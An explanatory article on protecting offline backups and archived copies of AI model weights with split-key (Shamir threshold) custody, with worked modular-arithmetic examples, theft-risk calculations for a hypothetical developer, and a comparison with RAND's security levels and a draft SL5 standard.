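# Split-Key Custody for Offline Backups and Archived Copies of AI Model Weights

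## Stored copies of model weights and how a split key protects them

Split-key custody prevents any single person from opening an encrypted file. The file's owner divides the decryption key into pieces called shares and gives each one to a different custodian, who may be a person or an organisation. A minimum number of custodians, called the quorum, must act together to open the file. This arrangement is usually written as t-of-n, so a 3-of-5 quorum requires any three of the five custodians. The mathematics dates from 1979. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020), a study of what goes wrong when people use such schemes in practice, mentions Sunder, a tool the Freedom of the Press Foundation made for journalists with long-term secrets such as the Snowden archives.

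Besides the models they run for customers, AI developers keep copies that almost nobody reads: checkpoints left over from training, backups in case of fire or sabotage, and old versions withdrawn from service. These copies seem suited to split-key protection, but no known public account describes in detail a developer using it for them. Most of the practical evidence therefore comes from other long-lived secrets, such as password vaults, election keys and the root keys of the internet's naming system.

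The asset to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has the files containing them can run the model. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, compared the cost of building a leading model with the cost of abusing a stolen one. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network, and the computing power to run it. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to a stolen copy.

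A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. A company can disable a stolen password or certificate by changing or revoking it, but stolen weights keep working indefinitely on any suitable machine, and each holder can make more copies. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND also noted that securing particular copies has no further value once a developer has released the model's weights to the public, so a split key for secrecy is worth considering only for weights that are still private.

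### The copies a developer keeps

The served copy is the one used to answer users' requests. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as files that someone must decrypt and deploy before they are useful, and treats the need to keep them online as what distinguishes them from other valuable software. A served copy is therefore always decrypted, so a split key can do little to protect it.

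Developers constantly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training, because large training runs keep breaking. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for saving and restoring checkpoints, reports that 419 of 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 were unexpected failures of GPUs or whole machines. Those failures averaged nearly eight a day. No quorum of people could assemble that often to unlock the latest checkpoint, so the machines must be able to read it unaided during a run.

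A checkpoint from which training can resume is also much bigger than the model's weights alone. The training algorithm, usually Adam, keeps a high-precision master copy of every weight and two running statistics for each. Han and colleagues count 2 bytes per parameter for the weights in the 16-bit format used for computation and another 12 for the master copy and the statistics. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has 2 terabytes (TB) of weights and a 14 TB checkpoint. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), training cannot properly restart without this optimizer state, which accounts for most of a checkpoint's size.

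Measured checkpoint sizes fit the arithmetic. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,863 GiB (about 2 TB) for a resumable checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model, or about 12 bytes per parameter. The 2 bytes missing from the calculated size are presumably the 16-bit working copy, which software can regenerate from the master copy. For another model, *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports 923 GB for the resumable checkpoint and about 225 GB for the weights alone. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimizer state, so the resumable checkpoint's larger size gives no protection once it has been decrypted.

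Most checkpoints are short-lived. TierCheck keeps recent ones in the memory of the training machine and a neighbouring machine, sends full snapshots to remote storage less often, and clears the memory copies once the remote snapshot is safe. The *FlashNext-RL* team wrote its resumable checkpoints to a drive inside the training machine, which took about 70 seconds, and accepted that they would be lost if the machine was replaced. Split custody is a serious option only for the checkpoints that a developer puts into storage after the run has moved on.

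A disaster-recovery copy lets the developer restore the model if the working copies are destroyed. The weights alone are enough to restart a service, but a developer that also wants to continue training must store the larger checkpoint. An archived copy, such as the weights of a retired version, is meant for long-term storage, and the developer may never open it.

### Two layers of encryption

Splitting the weights themselves among the custodians would be possible but wasteful. TU Berlin's textbook chapter *The (t, n)-Threshold Problem* shows that if fewer shares than the quorum must reveal nothing about the secret, each share must hold at least as much information as the secret. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, two shares reveal nothing and a third completes the secret, so the third must contain as much information as the whole secret. For a 14 TB checkpoint, each of five custodians would have to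 store 14 TB.

The remedy is to encrypt the large file and split only a key. Kacsmar and colleagues call this the "Extended Mode" of secret sharing, and note that Sunder requires it for any secret above 1 MB. A developer with many stored copies would add one more layer:

1. For each stored copy, software generates a random data key and encrypts the terabytes with it.
2. The software encrypts the data key under a second key, the archive key, and stores the result beside the encrypted weights. It then deletes the plain data key.
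3. The developer splits the archive key into shares, hands them to the custodians and deletes the whole key.

To recover a copy, a quorum of custodians makes the archive key usable again. The archive key then decrypts the data key, which decrypts the weights.

The archive key can be an ordinary 256-bit symmetric key, which takes 32 bytes, or the private half of a public-key pair, which may take up to a few thousand. A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts, so a machine needs the whole key every time it stores a new copy. A developer that adds a copy each week would have to call the custodians together each week or leave the whole key accessible between backups, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it. With a public-key pair, the backup machine holds only the public half, which can encrypt data keys but not decrypt them, so the custodians meet only for a recovery.

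The second layer also makes the archive key easy to replace, since the developer re-encrypts only a small data key for each copy, not terabytes of weights. But a single archive key protecting fifty models can unlock all fifty, so a developer may prefer to use several.

Encryption doesn't protect a stored file from being lost or destroyed. In an example by Kacsmar and colleagues, a journalist splits a key among three people but leaves the only encrypted copy of the documents on one laptop, so anyone who destroys the laptop destroys the documents. Keeping more copies of the encrypted file solves this problem but takes more storage. Kacsmar and colleagues point out that a group that cares most about availability might even release the encrypted file publicly, though few AI developers would do this with model weights. Key splitting guarantees only that too few shares reveal nothing about the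 archive key. The terabytes of weights are protected by ordinary encryption, which an attacker with a copy of the file can spend decades trying to break.

The protection also depends on deleting the whole key after splitting it. The person or device that splits the key, known as the dealer, holds all of it for a while. Kacsmar and colleagues observe that if the dealer's machine keeps a copy, an attacker can target that machine instead of the custodians. They add that secure deletion is difficult to verify.

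### Shamir's scheme

The standard method of splitting a key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Shamir begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and every scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's method replaces the padlocks and keys with one number for each scientist.

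It rests on a fact from school algebra. Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general t points fix a curve whose equation has t coefficients. To split a secret so that any t of n custodians can recover it, the dealer does the following:

1. Choose a prime number p larger than both the secret and n. All arithmetic is then modulo p, meaning that only the remainder after division by p counts.
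2. Write a polynomial whose constant term is the secret and whose other t − 1 coefficients are random numbers from 0 to p − 1.
3. Give custodian 1 the value of the polynomial at x = 1, custodian 2 the value at x = 2, and so on up to n.
4. Destroy the polynomial and the secret.

Take a 3-of-5 quorum, the prime 17 and the secret 7. Suppose the random coefficients come out as 3 and 5. The polynomial is

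f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

and the shares are f(1) = 15, f(2) = 16, f(3) = 10, f(4) = 14 and f(5) = 11. For instance, f(3) is 7 + 9 + 45 = 61, which leaves 10 after three seventeens.

Now custodians 1, 3 and 5 want the secret back. It is the value of the curve at x = 0, and they can get it without working out the whole polynomial. A formula named after Lagrange gives each share a multiplier that depends only on which custodians are present. For custodian 1 the multiplier is

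(0 − 3)(0 − 5) / ((1 − 3)(1 − 5)) = 15/8.

Dividing by 8 modulo 17 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120, which leaves remainder 1. So the multiplier is 15 × 15 = 225, or 4. The same steps give 5/(−4) = 3 for custodian 3 and 3/8 = 11 for custodian 5. The custodians multiply and add:

4 × 15 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 60 + 30 + 121 = 211 = 12 × 17 + 7.

The remainder is 7, the secret.

Suppose instead that a thief has only shares 1 and 3, with values 15 and 10. The thief can pick any candidate secret s between 0 and 16 and look for a polynomial that starts at s and passes through both shares. There is always exactly one, with coefficients 1 − 7s and 6s − 3 modulo 17. Four of the seventeen look like this:

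| Candidate secret | Polynomial that fits shares 1 and 3 | Share 5 in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x + 14x² | 15 |
| 7 | 7 + 3x + 5x² | 11 |
| 8 | 8 + 13x + 11x² | 8 |
| 16 | 16 + 8x + 8x² | 1 |

The dealer picked the two random coefficients from 17 × 17 = 289 equally likely pairs, and each candidate secret matches exactly one of those pairs. So the two shares make no secret more likely than it was before the theft, however much computing power the thief has. The thief can still guess the key and test each guess on the stolen file, which is quick with 17 possible keys but hopeless with a 256-bit key. The two shares do not shorten that search. For long keys, Shamir suggests cutting the secret into blocks and splitting each one separately.

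The basic scheme cannot detect a wrong contribution. If custodian 5 hands in 12, by mistake or malice, the sum becomes 222 and the answer 1, with no sign of an error. In *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin of the US standards institute NIST, Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) point to verifiable secret sharing as a remedy, because it lets participants check one another's contributions. In a weight archive, the custodians would normally notice a wrong archive key because it would fail to open the data key. But they might not know who was responsible, and finding out could delay an urgent recovery.

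Shamir also showed how to replace all the shares while keeping the secret, which is called a share refresh. The dealer draws a new polynomial with the same constant term, say 7 + 11x + 2x², and distributes its values. Old and new shares cannot be combined to recover the secret. For example, old shares 1 and 3 with the new share 5, which is 10, give 13 instead of 7. A thief who collects one share a year cannot recover the secret if the refreshes happen often enough and the custodians destroy their old shares. An archive meant to last decades needs this more than a short project does, because its custodians will change jobs and die. A refresh does not help if three shares from the same set have already leaked.

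Shamir recommended splitting a key into n = 2t − 1 shares, where t is the number needed to rebuild it. A 3-of-5 split fits this rule. If two shares are lost, the owner can still recover the key, but a thief who obtains two of the remaining three cannot. Any three custodians can open the archive together or keep it closed by refusing to take part. If three shares are lost, the archive can never be opened.

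### Reconstruction and threshold decryption

In the scheme described so far, the custodians reconstruct the archive key by bringing their shares to one machine, which joins them and holds the whole key for a time. Shamir gives the example of company executives who insert magnetic cards into a device that assembles the key for signing cheques, signs, and then destroys the key. The scheme is weakest while the key is assembled, because malware on the recovery machine or a dishonest operator could save it. Whoever obtains the saved key can open every copy under it without the custodians. Kacsmar and colleagues therefore recommend using secrets and shares only once. For an archive, this would mean making a new archive key after each recovery and re-encrypting the remaining data keys. Even then, a thief who has the old archive key and an old backup of the encrypted data keys can still open the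 weights those data keys lock.

Threshold decryption works without reassembling the key. Each custodian uses a share of the key to compute a partial result, and somebody combines the partial results. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines such schemes as distributed computations that do the work of an ordinary cryptographic algorithm "without combining the private/secret key in any single place".

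In a family of public-key systems named after the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the private key is an exponent, which is 7 with the numbers above. A locked data key comes with a number c, and unlocking it requires c⁷. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 keep their shares of 15, 10 and 11 secret and return c¹⁵, c¹⁰ and c¹¹. Whoever runs the recovery raises these results to the Lagrange multipliers 4, 3 and 11 respectively and multiplies them together, which gives c to the power 60 + 30 + 121 = 211. In a number system where exponents repeat every 17 steps, c²¹¹ equals c⁷, so the data key can be unlocked without anyone seeing the 7. At realistic sizes, nobody can feasibly work out 15 from c¹⁵ either. The custodians can also create the key jointly, so that no dealer ever holds it, as Brandão, Davidson and colleagues describe.

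With threshold decryption, an attacker who controls the recovery machine can steal only the model being recovered, because its data key and weights still appear whole on that machine but the archive key does not. With reconstruction, the attacker can also take the archive key and open the rest of the archive. The difference is small for a developer with a single backup and grows with the number of copies under one key.

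Threshold decryption is more complex than secret sharing. A custodian can keep a Shamir share on paper in a safe for ten years, but threshold decryption requires every custodian to have a working device and compatible software. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues warn that the extra communication channels may give attackers new openings, and that splitting a key among several parties does not by itself make a system safer than a conventional one. They present secret sharing as a way to protect data at rest, when nobody needs to use the secret, and threshold schemes as the way to use a key without recombining it. An archive spends nearly all its time at rest if recoveries are rare, which favours secret sharing as long as the recovery machine is clean.

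Standards are also unfinished. The NIST call covers decryption with RSA, the newer quantum-resistant system ML-KEM and the symmetric cipher AES, but it is a request for proposals from researchers and does not set a standard. The process was still in its preview phase in autumn 2026, when NIST scheduled 24 talks on planned submissions for four days between 30 September and 13 October.

### Approval rules in software

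Many systems get a similar effect without splitting the key. A key-management service stores the whole archive key, and its software blocks any use of the key until, for example, three named employees have approved the request. To those employees, this can feel the same as a 3-of-5 quorum.

When a software rule controls approvals, the complete key still exists. Depending on the product and who runs it, an administrator of the service may be able to change the number of approvals required, add approvers, or copy the key from memory or a backup. Some firms keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to use keys without releasing them. This makes copying much harder, but someone with enough authority over the device may still be able to change its rules. Brandão and Peralta make the general point that any single party with access to a key is a point of failure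 for the whole system. With a split key, the whole key does not exist anywhere between recoveries, so an administrator with full control of the storage system has no setting to change and cannot decrypt the files.

Software rules have some advantages over key shares. They work in minutes, can log every request, and let the company remove a departing employee's access at once, whereas a former employee's share keeps working until the next refresh. A developer can use both, with a software rule that records and delays each request before it goes to the custodians.

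The advantage of a split key depends on where the shares are kept. Kacsmar and colleagues note that a device holding a quorum of shares is a single point of failure. Five shares on five servers have the same weakness if one administrator's account controls all five, because that person can collect a quorum of three without asking anyone. The split key is then no stronger than the software rule it was supposed to improve on.

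## One model, four copies: where a split key reduces the risk of theft

An imaginary developer keeps four copies of one model's weights. The served copy runs all year to serve customers. Researchers load a stored checkpoint for one full day each month. Engineers restore the disaster-recovery copy twice a year, for four hours each time, to make sure it works. The developer keeps the fourth, an archived copy, for after the model's retirement and opens it for perhaps two hours a year.

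Every number about this developer, including the theft risks below, is an assumption. The numbers are useful for working out how risks combine, but not for estimating the risk at a real company.

| Copy | Assumed use | Hours readable per year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served copy | Always running | 8,760 | 100% |
| Stored checkpoint | 12 days | 288 | 3.3% |
| Disaster-recovery copy | Two restores of 4 hours | 8 | 0.09% |
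| Archived copy | One opening of 2 hours | 2 | 0.02% |

The low figures for the last three copies depend on keeping the archive key unavailable between openings. If a key-management service holds the whole key, anyone who controls the service can decrypt the backup at any time, which makes the backup as exposed as the served copy. Splitting the key reduces the time in which the backup can be decrypted from 8,760 hours a year to 8.

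A short window also forces a thief to hurry. RAND argues that the terabyte size of leading models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A thief with a year of access to a served copy can take 2 TB at half a megabit per second, which is slower than a video call. Taking the same file during a four-hour restore requires 1.1 gigabits per second. But the risk does not fall in proportion to the hours of exposure, because a thief who captures the 32-byte data key during the restore can copy the encrypted file before or afterwards and decrypt it elsewhere.

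### The easiest path

Leave the checkpoint and the archived copy aside for a moment. Suppose that each year a thief has a 5% chance of getting the weights from the served copy and a 3% chance of getting them from the backup, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that the weights leak by at least one route is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 7.9%.

Now the developer splits the backup's key, and the backup risk falls to 0.2%. The total becomes

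1 − 0.95 × 0.998 = 5.2%.

The backup is fifteen times safer, but the total risk has fallen by only about a third. The developer could have done slightly better by leaving the backup unchanged and cutting the served copy's risk from 5% to 2%, which would have brought the total risk to 4.9%.

Even the drop to 5.2% depends on thieves not changing their plans. A thief who wants the weights doesn't care which copy they come from, and one who finds the backup locked may put more effort into the served copy. If that raises the served copy's risk from 5% to 7%, the total is 7.2%, and the quorum has reduced the risk very little.

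The same quorum removes a larger share of the risk once the developer retires the model and deletes the served copies. The stored copy is then the only one left to steal, so the total risk of theft falls from 3% to 0.2% a year. Over ten years at those rates, the chance of theft is 26% without the quorum and 2% with it. A retired model may be worth less to a thief by then, but the developer has few other ways to protect it.

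This benefit depends on the other copies being gone. A forgotten checkpoint on a research cluster, with its own 3% risk, would bring the total risk back to 3.2%. Before paying for an elaborate quorum, a developer should search for stray copies, including any on cloud partners' machines.

### How many custodians a thief must compromise

The assumed drop from 3% to 0.2% needs some support. Suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance per year of losing control of a share, whether through hacking, bribery or threats, and that these events are independent. A 3-of-5 quorum has ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three custodians fail is

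10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%.

Adding the small chances of four or five failures brings the total to 0.12%. If one person held the whole key, the chance would be 5%. If five people each held the whole key, so that any of them could restore the backup alone, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. These are the chances of a thief getting the key, and the thief also needs the encrypted file. The 0.12% leaves a little room within the assumed 0.2% for other routes, such as theft during a restore.

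A developer can end up with the 23% arrangement by accident. The file-encryption tool age can encrypt one file to several people's public keys, and each person can then open it alone. A developer who mistakes this for shared control and lists five custodians gives a thief five chances to steal a complete key. To require a quorum, the developer must encrypt the file to a single archive key and split its private half with Shamir's scheme.

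The choice of quorum matters too. Distrust, a firm that publishes a manual for quorum-protected keys, describes two numbers that an organisation has to balance. The "wrench factor" is the number of people an attacker must coerce, and the "bus factor" is the number of custodians the organisation can lose before it locks itself out. The manual recommends at least 2-of-3 and lists 3-of-5, 2-of-6 and 5-of-7 as more resilient choices. Under the 5% assumption these differ greatly in their resistance to theft:

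| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief gets the key | With an added 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, each with the whole key | 23% | 23% |
| One person with the whole key | 5% | 6% |
| 2-of-6 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

The 2-of-6 quorum is resilient only against lost shares. A thief can rebuild the key from any of fifteen pairs of shares, so the key is more than four times as likely to be stolen as under 2-of-3.

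All these results are sensitive to the assumed 5% chance that a given custodian is compromised. If that chance is 10%, the probability that an attacker compromises a 3-of-5 quorum is 0.86%, and if it is 20%, the probability is 5.8%. A quorum of careless custodians can therefore be less secure than one careful custodian with a 5% chance of compromise.

These figures also cover only one year, and a thief can keep a stolen share and wait for more. If each share has a 5% chance of leaking each year, it has a 40% chance of having leaked after ten years, and the chance that at least three of the five have leaked is 32%. If the custodians refresh their shares every year and destroy the old ones, the chance that a thief gets three shares from the same year at some point in the ten years is about 1.2%. For a long-lived archive, regular refreshes matter more than the choice between 3-of-5 and 4-of-5.

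Keeping a complete copy of the archive key can undo the protection gained by splitting it. A developer worried about losing shares may put such a copy in an executive's safe. If the safe has the same 5% risk as any other holder, the chance that the key is stolen rises from 0.12% to 5.1%. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), a review of 77 papers on recovering keys, mostly for cryptocurrency, found throughout the field that mechanisms that save owners from being locked out also create new routes for theft and insider abuse.

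### Shared causes

The right-hand column of the table adds a single event that exposes every share at once. Suppose all five custodians keep their shares in the same company password manager, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of breaking into it. The 3-of-5 quorum now falls with probability

1 − 0.99 × 0.9988 = 1.1%.

The password manager accounts for about nine-tenths of the 1.1% total. Raising the quorum to 4-of-5 makes coincidental failures nearly forty times rarer but only lowers the total to 1.0%. Moving the shares out of the password manager instead brings the total back to 0.12%. In the retired-model example, the shared password manager would raise the yearly risk from 0.2% to about 1.2% if the thief already had the encrypted file.

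Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators, which can all fail from a single cause. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple way to model this, called the beta factor. The analyst takes the total failure rate of one component and assigns a fraction, β, to causes that disable the whole group. The rest counts as independent failure. If each custodian has a 5% total risk of compromise, a shared cause becomes a greater danger than separate compromises that happen to coincide once β is a little over 2%, meaning that about one in 46 of the events that compromise a custodian compromises them all.

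The beta factor ignores causes that affect only part of the group. Such causes matter for a quorum, because a flaw in one brand of phone is enough to open the archive if three of the five custodians use that brand. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed method that assigns separate probabilities to two failures, three failures and so on.

Independence is also harder to arrange than it looks. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, describe a developer that splits users' backup keys across servers at several cloud providers. Because the developer administers all the servers, an attacker with the developer's credentials can recover every user's key. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) reports that some companies consider physically separate servers sufficient even when one administrator controls them all. It rejects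 that view and adds that if all the servers are in one cloud datacentre, a malicious employee of the provider could read each server's memory.

A shared screen can also be a common cause. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wallet required approval from at least three people. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the attackers compromised a developer's computer at the wallet's supplier and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The staff saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. A weight archive can have the same weakness, even though its custodians decrypt a file rather than sign transactions. If they all rely on the same web page to see who wants a restore and where the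 weights will go, an attacker who controls that page can trick a quorum into cooperating.

Dauterman and colleagues say a good way to approximate independence is to have different organisations run the servers, on different clouds and hardware. Distrust similarly recommends varying the smart cards, ideally with two types for each key, so that one manufacturing fault does not disable or expose everything. But coordinating several organisations is slow and expensive. Dauterman and colleagues report that Meta, which used divided trust for a joint calculation with its advertisers, at first needed months to add each new advertiser. An archive that changes custodians every few years can probably tolerate such delays better than a service that constantly adds partners. Dauterman and colleagues consider splitting servers this way too difficult for many small organisations, and instead propose a design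 that lets users check what code each server is running.

Five employees of the same company will always have some risks in common, however carefully they store their key shares. They have the same chief executive, who may be able to order them to cooperate, and perhaps the same office. If people outside the company hold at least three of the five shares, the chief executive cannot assemble a quorum from staff alone, but the developer also cannot restore its own backup without outside help.

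### Writing every night, reading rarely

Backups suit a quorum because only reading them requires the custodians. A machine that holds only the public half of the archive key can write a new copy every night without them. Writing and reading can't be separated this way for a served copy, because serving the model requires reading its weights.

Distrust calls the public key a "one-way deposit box". In the setup its manual describes, the encrypted files are stored online with at least three providers, so that losing any one does no harm, and the private key is kept offline in shares. Encryption adds negligible storage. Age, for instance, adds around 200 bytes for each recipient and 16 bytes for every 64 KiB of data, or about 490 MB for 2 TB of weights. For most uses, Age's manual recommends keys that combine a conventional method with ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant system. This is particularly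 important for an archive, because a thief can keep an encrypted file until better computers can break the encryption.

SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to journalists, has long worked this way, though with one private key instead of a split one. SecureDrop's *Generate the Submission Key* explains that the system automatically encrypts each incoming message with a public key, while the private key stays in an isolated environment that never connects to the internet. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version, says that an attacker with full control of the server can alter or delete anything on it but cannot decrypt the submissions already stored there.

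But that attacker can read each new submission as it arrives, before the server encrypts it, and may find up to 24 hours of earlier ones in memory. The machine that writes weight backups has the same weakness. If it copies a 14 TB checkpoint every night at 10 gigabits per second, it handles readable weights for about 3.1 hours a night, or 1,100 hours a year, far more than the 8 hours of restores. The extra risk is small if the training machines write the backups themselves, because they hold the weights anyway. It is larger if the developer sends readable weights to a separate backup server. A retired model doesn't have this weakness, because nobody writes new copies of it.

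Encrypting backups with a public key still limits how long a break-in is useful to an attacker. In *Support asymmetric backups*, a discussion among users and developers of the backup program restic, one participant describes an attacker who steals a symmetric backup key and erases all traces of the break-in. The victim keeps uploading new backups, and the attacker downloads and decrypts them. An AI developer in this position would lose even models it trained after the break-in. If the machine that makes the backups has only a public key, the attacker must stay on it, or return, to get anything new.

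The attacker could also replace the public key with their own. They could then decrypt future backups, while the custodians could not, and the developer might not find out until a restore failed. Custodians can detect the change sooner by checking the key on the machine against the fingerprint they wrote down when they created the original key.

The restic project pointed out in an April 2018 summary that an attacker with the machine's storage credentials could still delete the whole repository. It concluded that the best defence also requires storage that blocks deletions.

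Checking the backups becomes harder too. A contributor to the duplicity-team mailing list, which serves another backup program, objected that a machine without the private key cannot verify its own backups, even though transfer errors and software bugs do corrupt them, and proposed encrypting each backup to a second key kept on the machine. This would be a mistake for weights, because anyone who broke into the machine could then read every old copy without the quorum. A safer partial check is to record a checksum, a short value calculated from the encrypted file, which any machine can recalculate later without a key. It detects damage in storage but not a backup that was faulty from the start. Only a trial restore, which needs the custodians, can rule that out.

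*How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme designed for this pattern of frequent writing and rare reading. Each custodian has an online part and an offline part, and needs the offline part only for recovery, not for making backups. In a trial with a quorum of 67 out of 100, creating a backup took 10 seconds and recovery took less than 2 milliseconds of computing, not counting the time to reach 67 people. The scheme also gives owners continual assurance that their keys are still safely stored. It protects signing keys and could not decrypt weights as it stands, but a weight archive could use the same division.

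### A separate key for each copy

Distrust's manual uses a single disaster-recovery key for everything in its online store. If model weights were stored this way, custodians who reconstructed the key on a compromised machine to open one model would expose every model in the store.

A shared key also puts a rarely opened copy at risk each time someone reconstructs the key to open a different copy. In the example, researchers open the checkpoint twelve times a year, engineers restore the disaster-recovery copy twice, and someone opens the archived copy once. If these copies share a key, the archived copy depends on fifteen safe reconstructions a year, most of them for routine research, instead of the one it would depend on with its own key.

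*Key groups*, a section of the documentation for SOPS, a tool that encrypts configuration files, shows a practical way to separate the keys. SOPS gives each file its own data key, splits that key into fragments with Shamir's scheme and encrypts each fragment to a different group of keys. Opening a file requires fragments from a set number of groups, for example two out of three. The encrypted fragments can be stored with the file, so each custodian has to keep only one private key, however many files there are. Without this encryption, five custodians of an archive of fifty models would have to keep 250 shares on paper or smart cards.

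Unless the user sets a lower threshold, SOPS requires a key from every group to decrypt a file, so losing all the keys in one group makes the file unreadable. Any single key in a group can open that group's fragment, so a group with six keys gives a thief six ways to obtain it.

If the recovery machine is compromised, separate data keys protect the models that aren't being recovered, as long as the custodians decrypt their fragments on their own devices and send only the results. If the custodians' private keys reach the machine, an attacker who controls it can open every model, as can a thief who steals a quorum of those keys directly. To limit that damage, the developer needs different custodians, or at least different private keys, for different models. A reasonable compromise is to use one set for the checkpoints that researchers open every month and another for the retired models that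 almost nobody opens.

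## What security standards and AI developers say about stored weights

Much of the published advice on storing model weights builds on RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which it drew up after interviewing 32 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes everything the lower levels require. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, a public service and installation at another organisation's site. Long-term storage is not one of them, but several of the rules cover every copy of the weights.

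| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where copies may be | Keys and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centres | At least 128-bit encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Servers only, never laptops | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations | Several people approve each full copy, and at most 20 people can make one |
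| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate setups with a hardware limit on outgoing data | For weights in use, keys exist only inside trusted hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or special tamperproof devices | No recovery route for a lost key |

RAND describes its security levels (SLs) as benchmarks, not a standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5, and RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

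SL2 does not address insiders, the attackers a quorum protects against best. Its rules also apply to copies that nobody is tracking, such as one a researcher has put on another server, so the developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or search its network for them regularly.

RAND's rule that all keys belong in a key management system also applies at every higher level. It fits split keys awkwardly, because five paper shares in five safes are not in any such system. But RAND intends the rule to keep keys out of plaintext and other easily exploitable formats, and paper shares arguably achieve this, since one or two shares reveal nothing about the key.

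### Approving a copy and opening a copy

At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. This rule controls who can create copies and is separate from a quorum, which controls who can read them. A developer can easily follow both rules for a retired model because it copies the weights into the archive only once.

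Nightly backups are harder to reconcile with approving each copy, because the backup machine described earlier holds only a public key and writes new copies without approval. RAND allows an approval to cover a predetermined number of copies, so a developer could approve seven backup slots, for example, and let the machine overwrite them in turn. This is a loose reading of approving each copy, but it keeps the number of copies fixed.

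The limit of 20 people probably includes the custodians, since any three of the five can produce a readable copy. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

SL3 also bars developers from storing weights, including encrypted backups, on machines shared with other organisations, as cloud machines commonly are. Following Distrust's advice to keep encrypted files with at least three online providers would break this rule if those providers used shared machines. RAND's wording includes no exception for encrypted files, although there is a good case for one, because a provider that holds only the encrypted file cannot read it without a quorum.

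### Getting a backup to a second site

A disaster-recovery copy has to be far enough from the working copies to survive whatever destroys them. The higher security levels make it difficult to move a copy that far. At SL4, hardware limits the data leaving a protected setup to a small fraction of the weights' size, and RAND suggests 5% a year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to reach another site. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network, so 2 TB of weights would take 40 months and a 14 TB checkpoint more than 23 years.

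RAND makes an exception for weights that leave inside a new kind of hardware security module, which would run the model but never release its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treats hardware-enforced custody of weights as something to develop.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a more practical route in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft places the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network, and any transfer above the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media.

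So a developer following the draft would need to use a courier for every full backup it sends to a second site. A split key suits this arrangement because the first site can encrypt the drive with the public half of the archive key. No secret key then has to travel, and a thief who steals the drive on the way would still need a quorum of key holders to decrypt it. The draft does not specify who should hold the key to such a drive.

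The draft also has no controls specifically for backups. Its 43 controls add to NIST's general catalogue of security measures, which has separate families for contingency planning and for protecting storage media. The draft includes nothing from either family because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on existing US government requirements, so later versions may cover backups.

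### Requiring two people

The draft's closest control to split-key custody is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve sensitive actions. Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to apply it especially to protected models and the keys that guard them. They accept "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows" as ways to enforce it.

The first method covers a split key, and the second covers an approval rule in software. The draft treats them as equally acceptable, although an administrator may be able to change a software rule. Software may be the only practical choice for weights in constant use, but the developer gives up little by splitting the key to a backup that engineers open twice a year.

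A quorum of two may also be too small. RAND's SL4 bars individuals and pairs from physically reaching the protected setup without further approval. A 2-of-3 quorum would let two people open the weights, but a 3-of-5 quorum would require a third.

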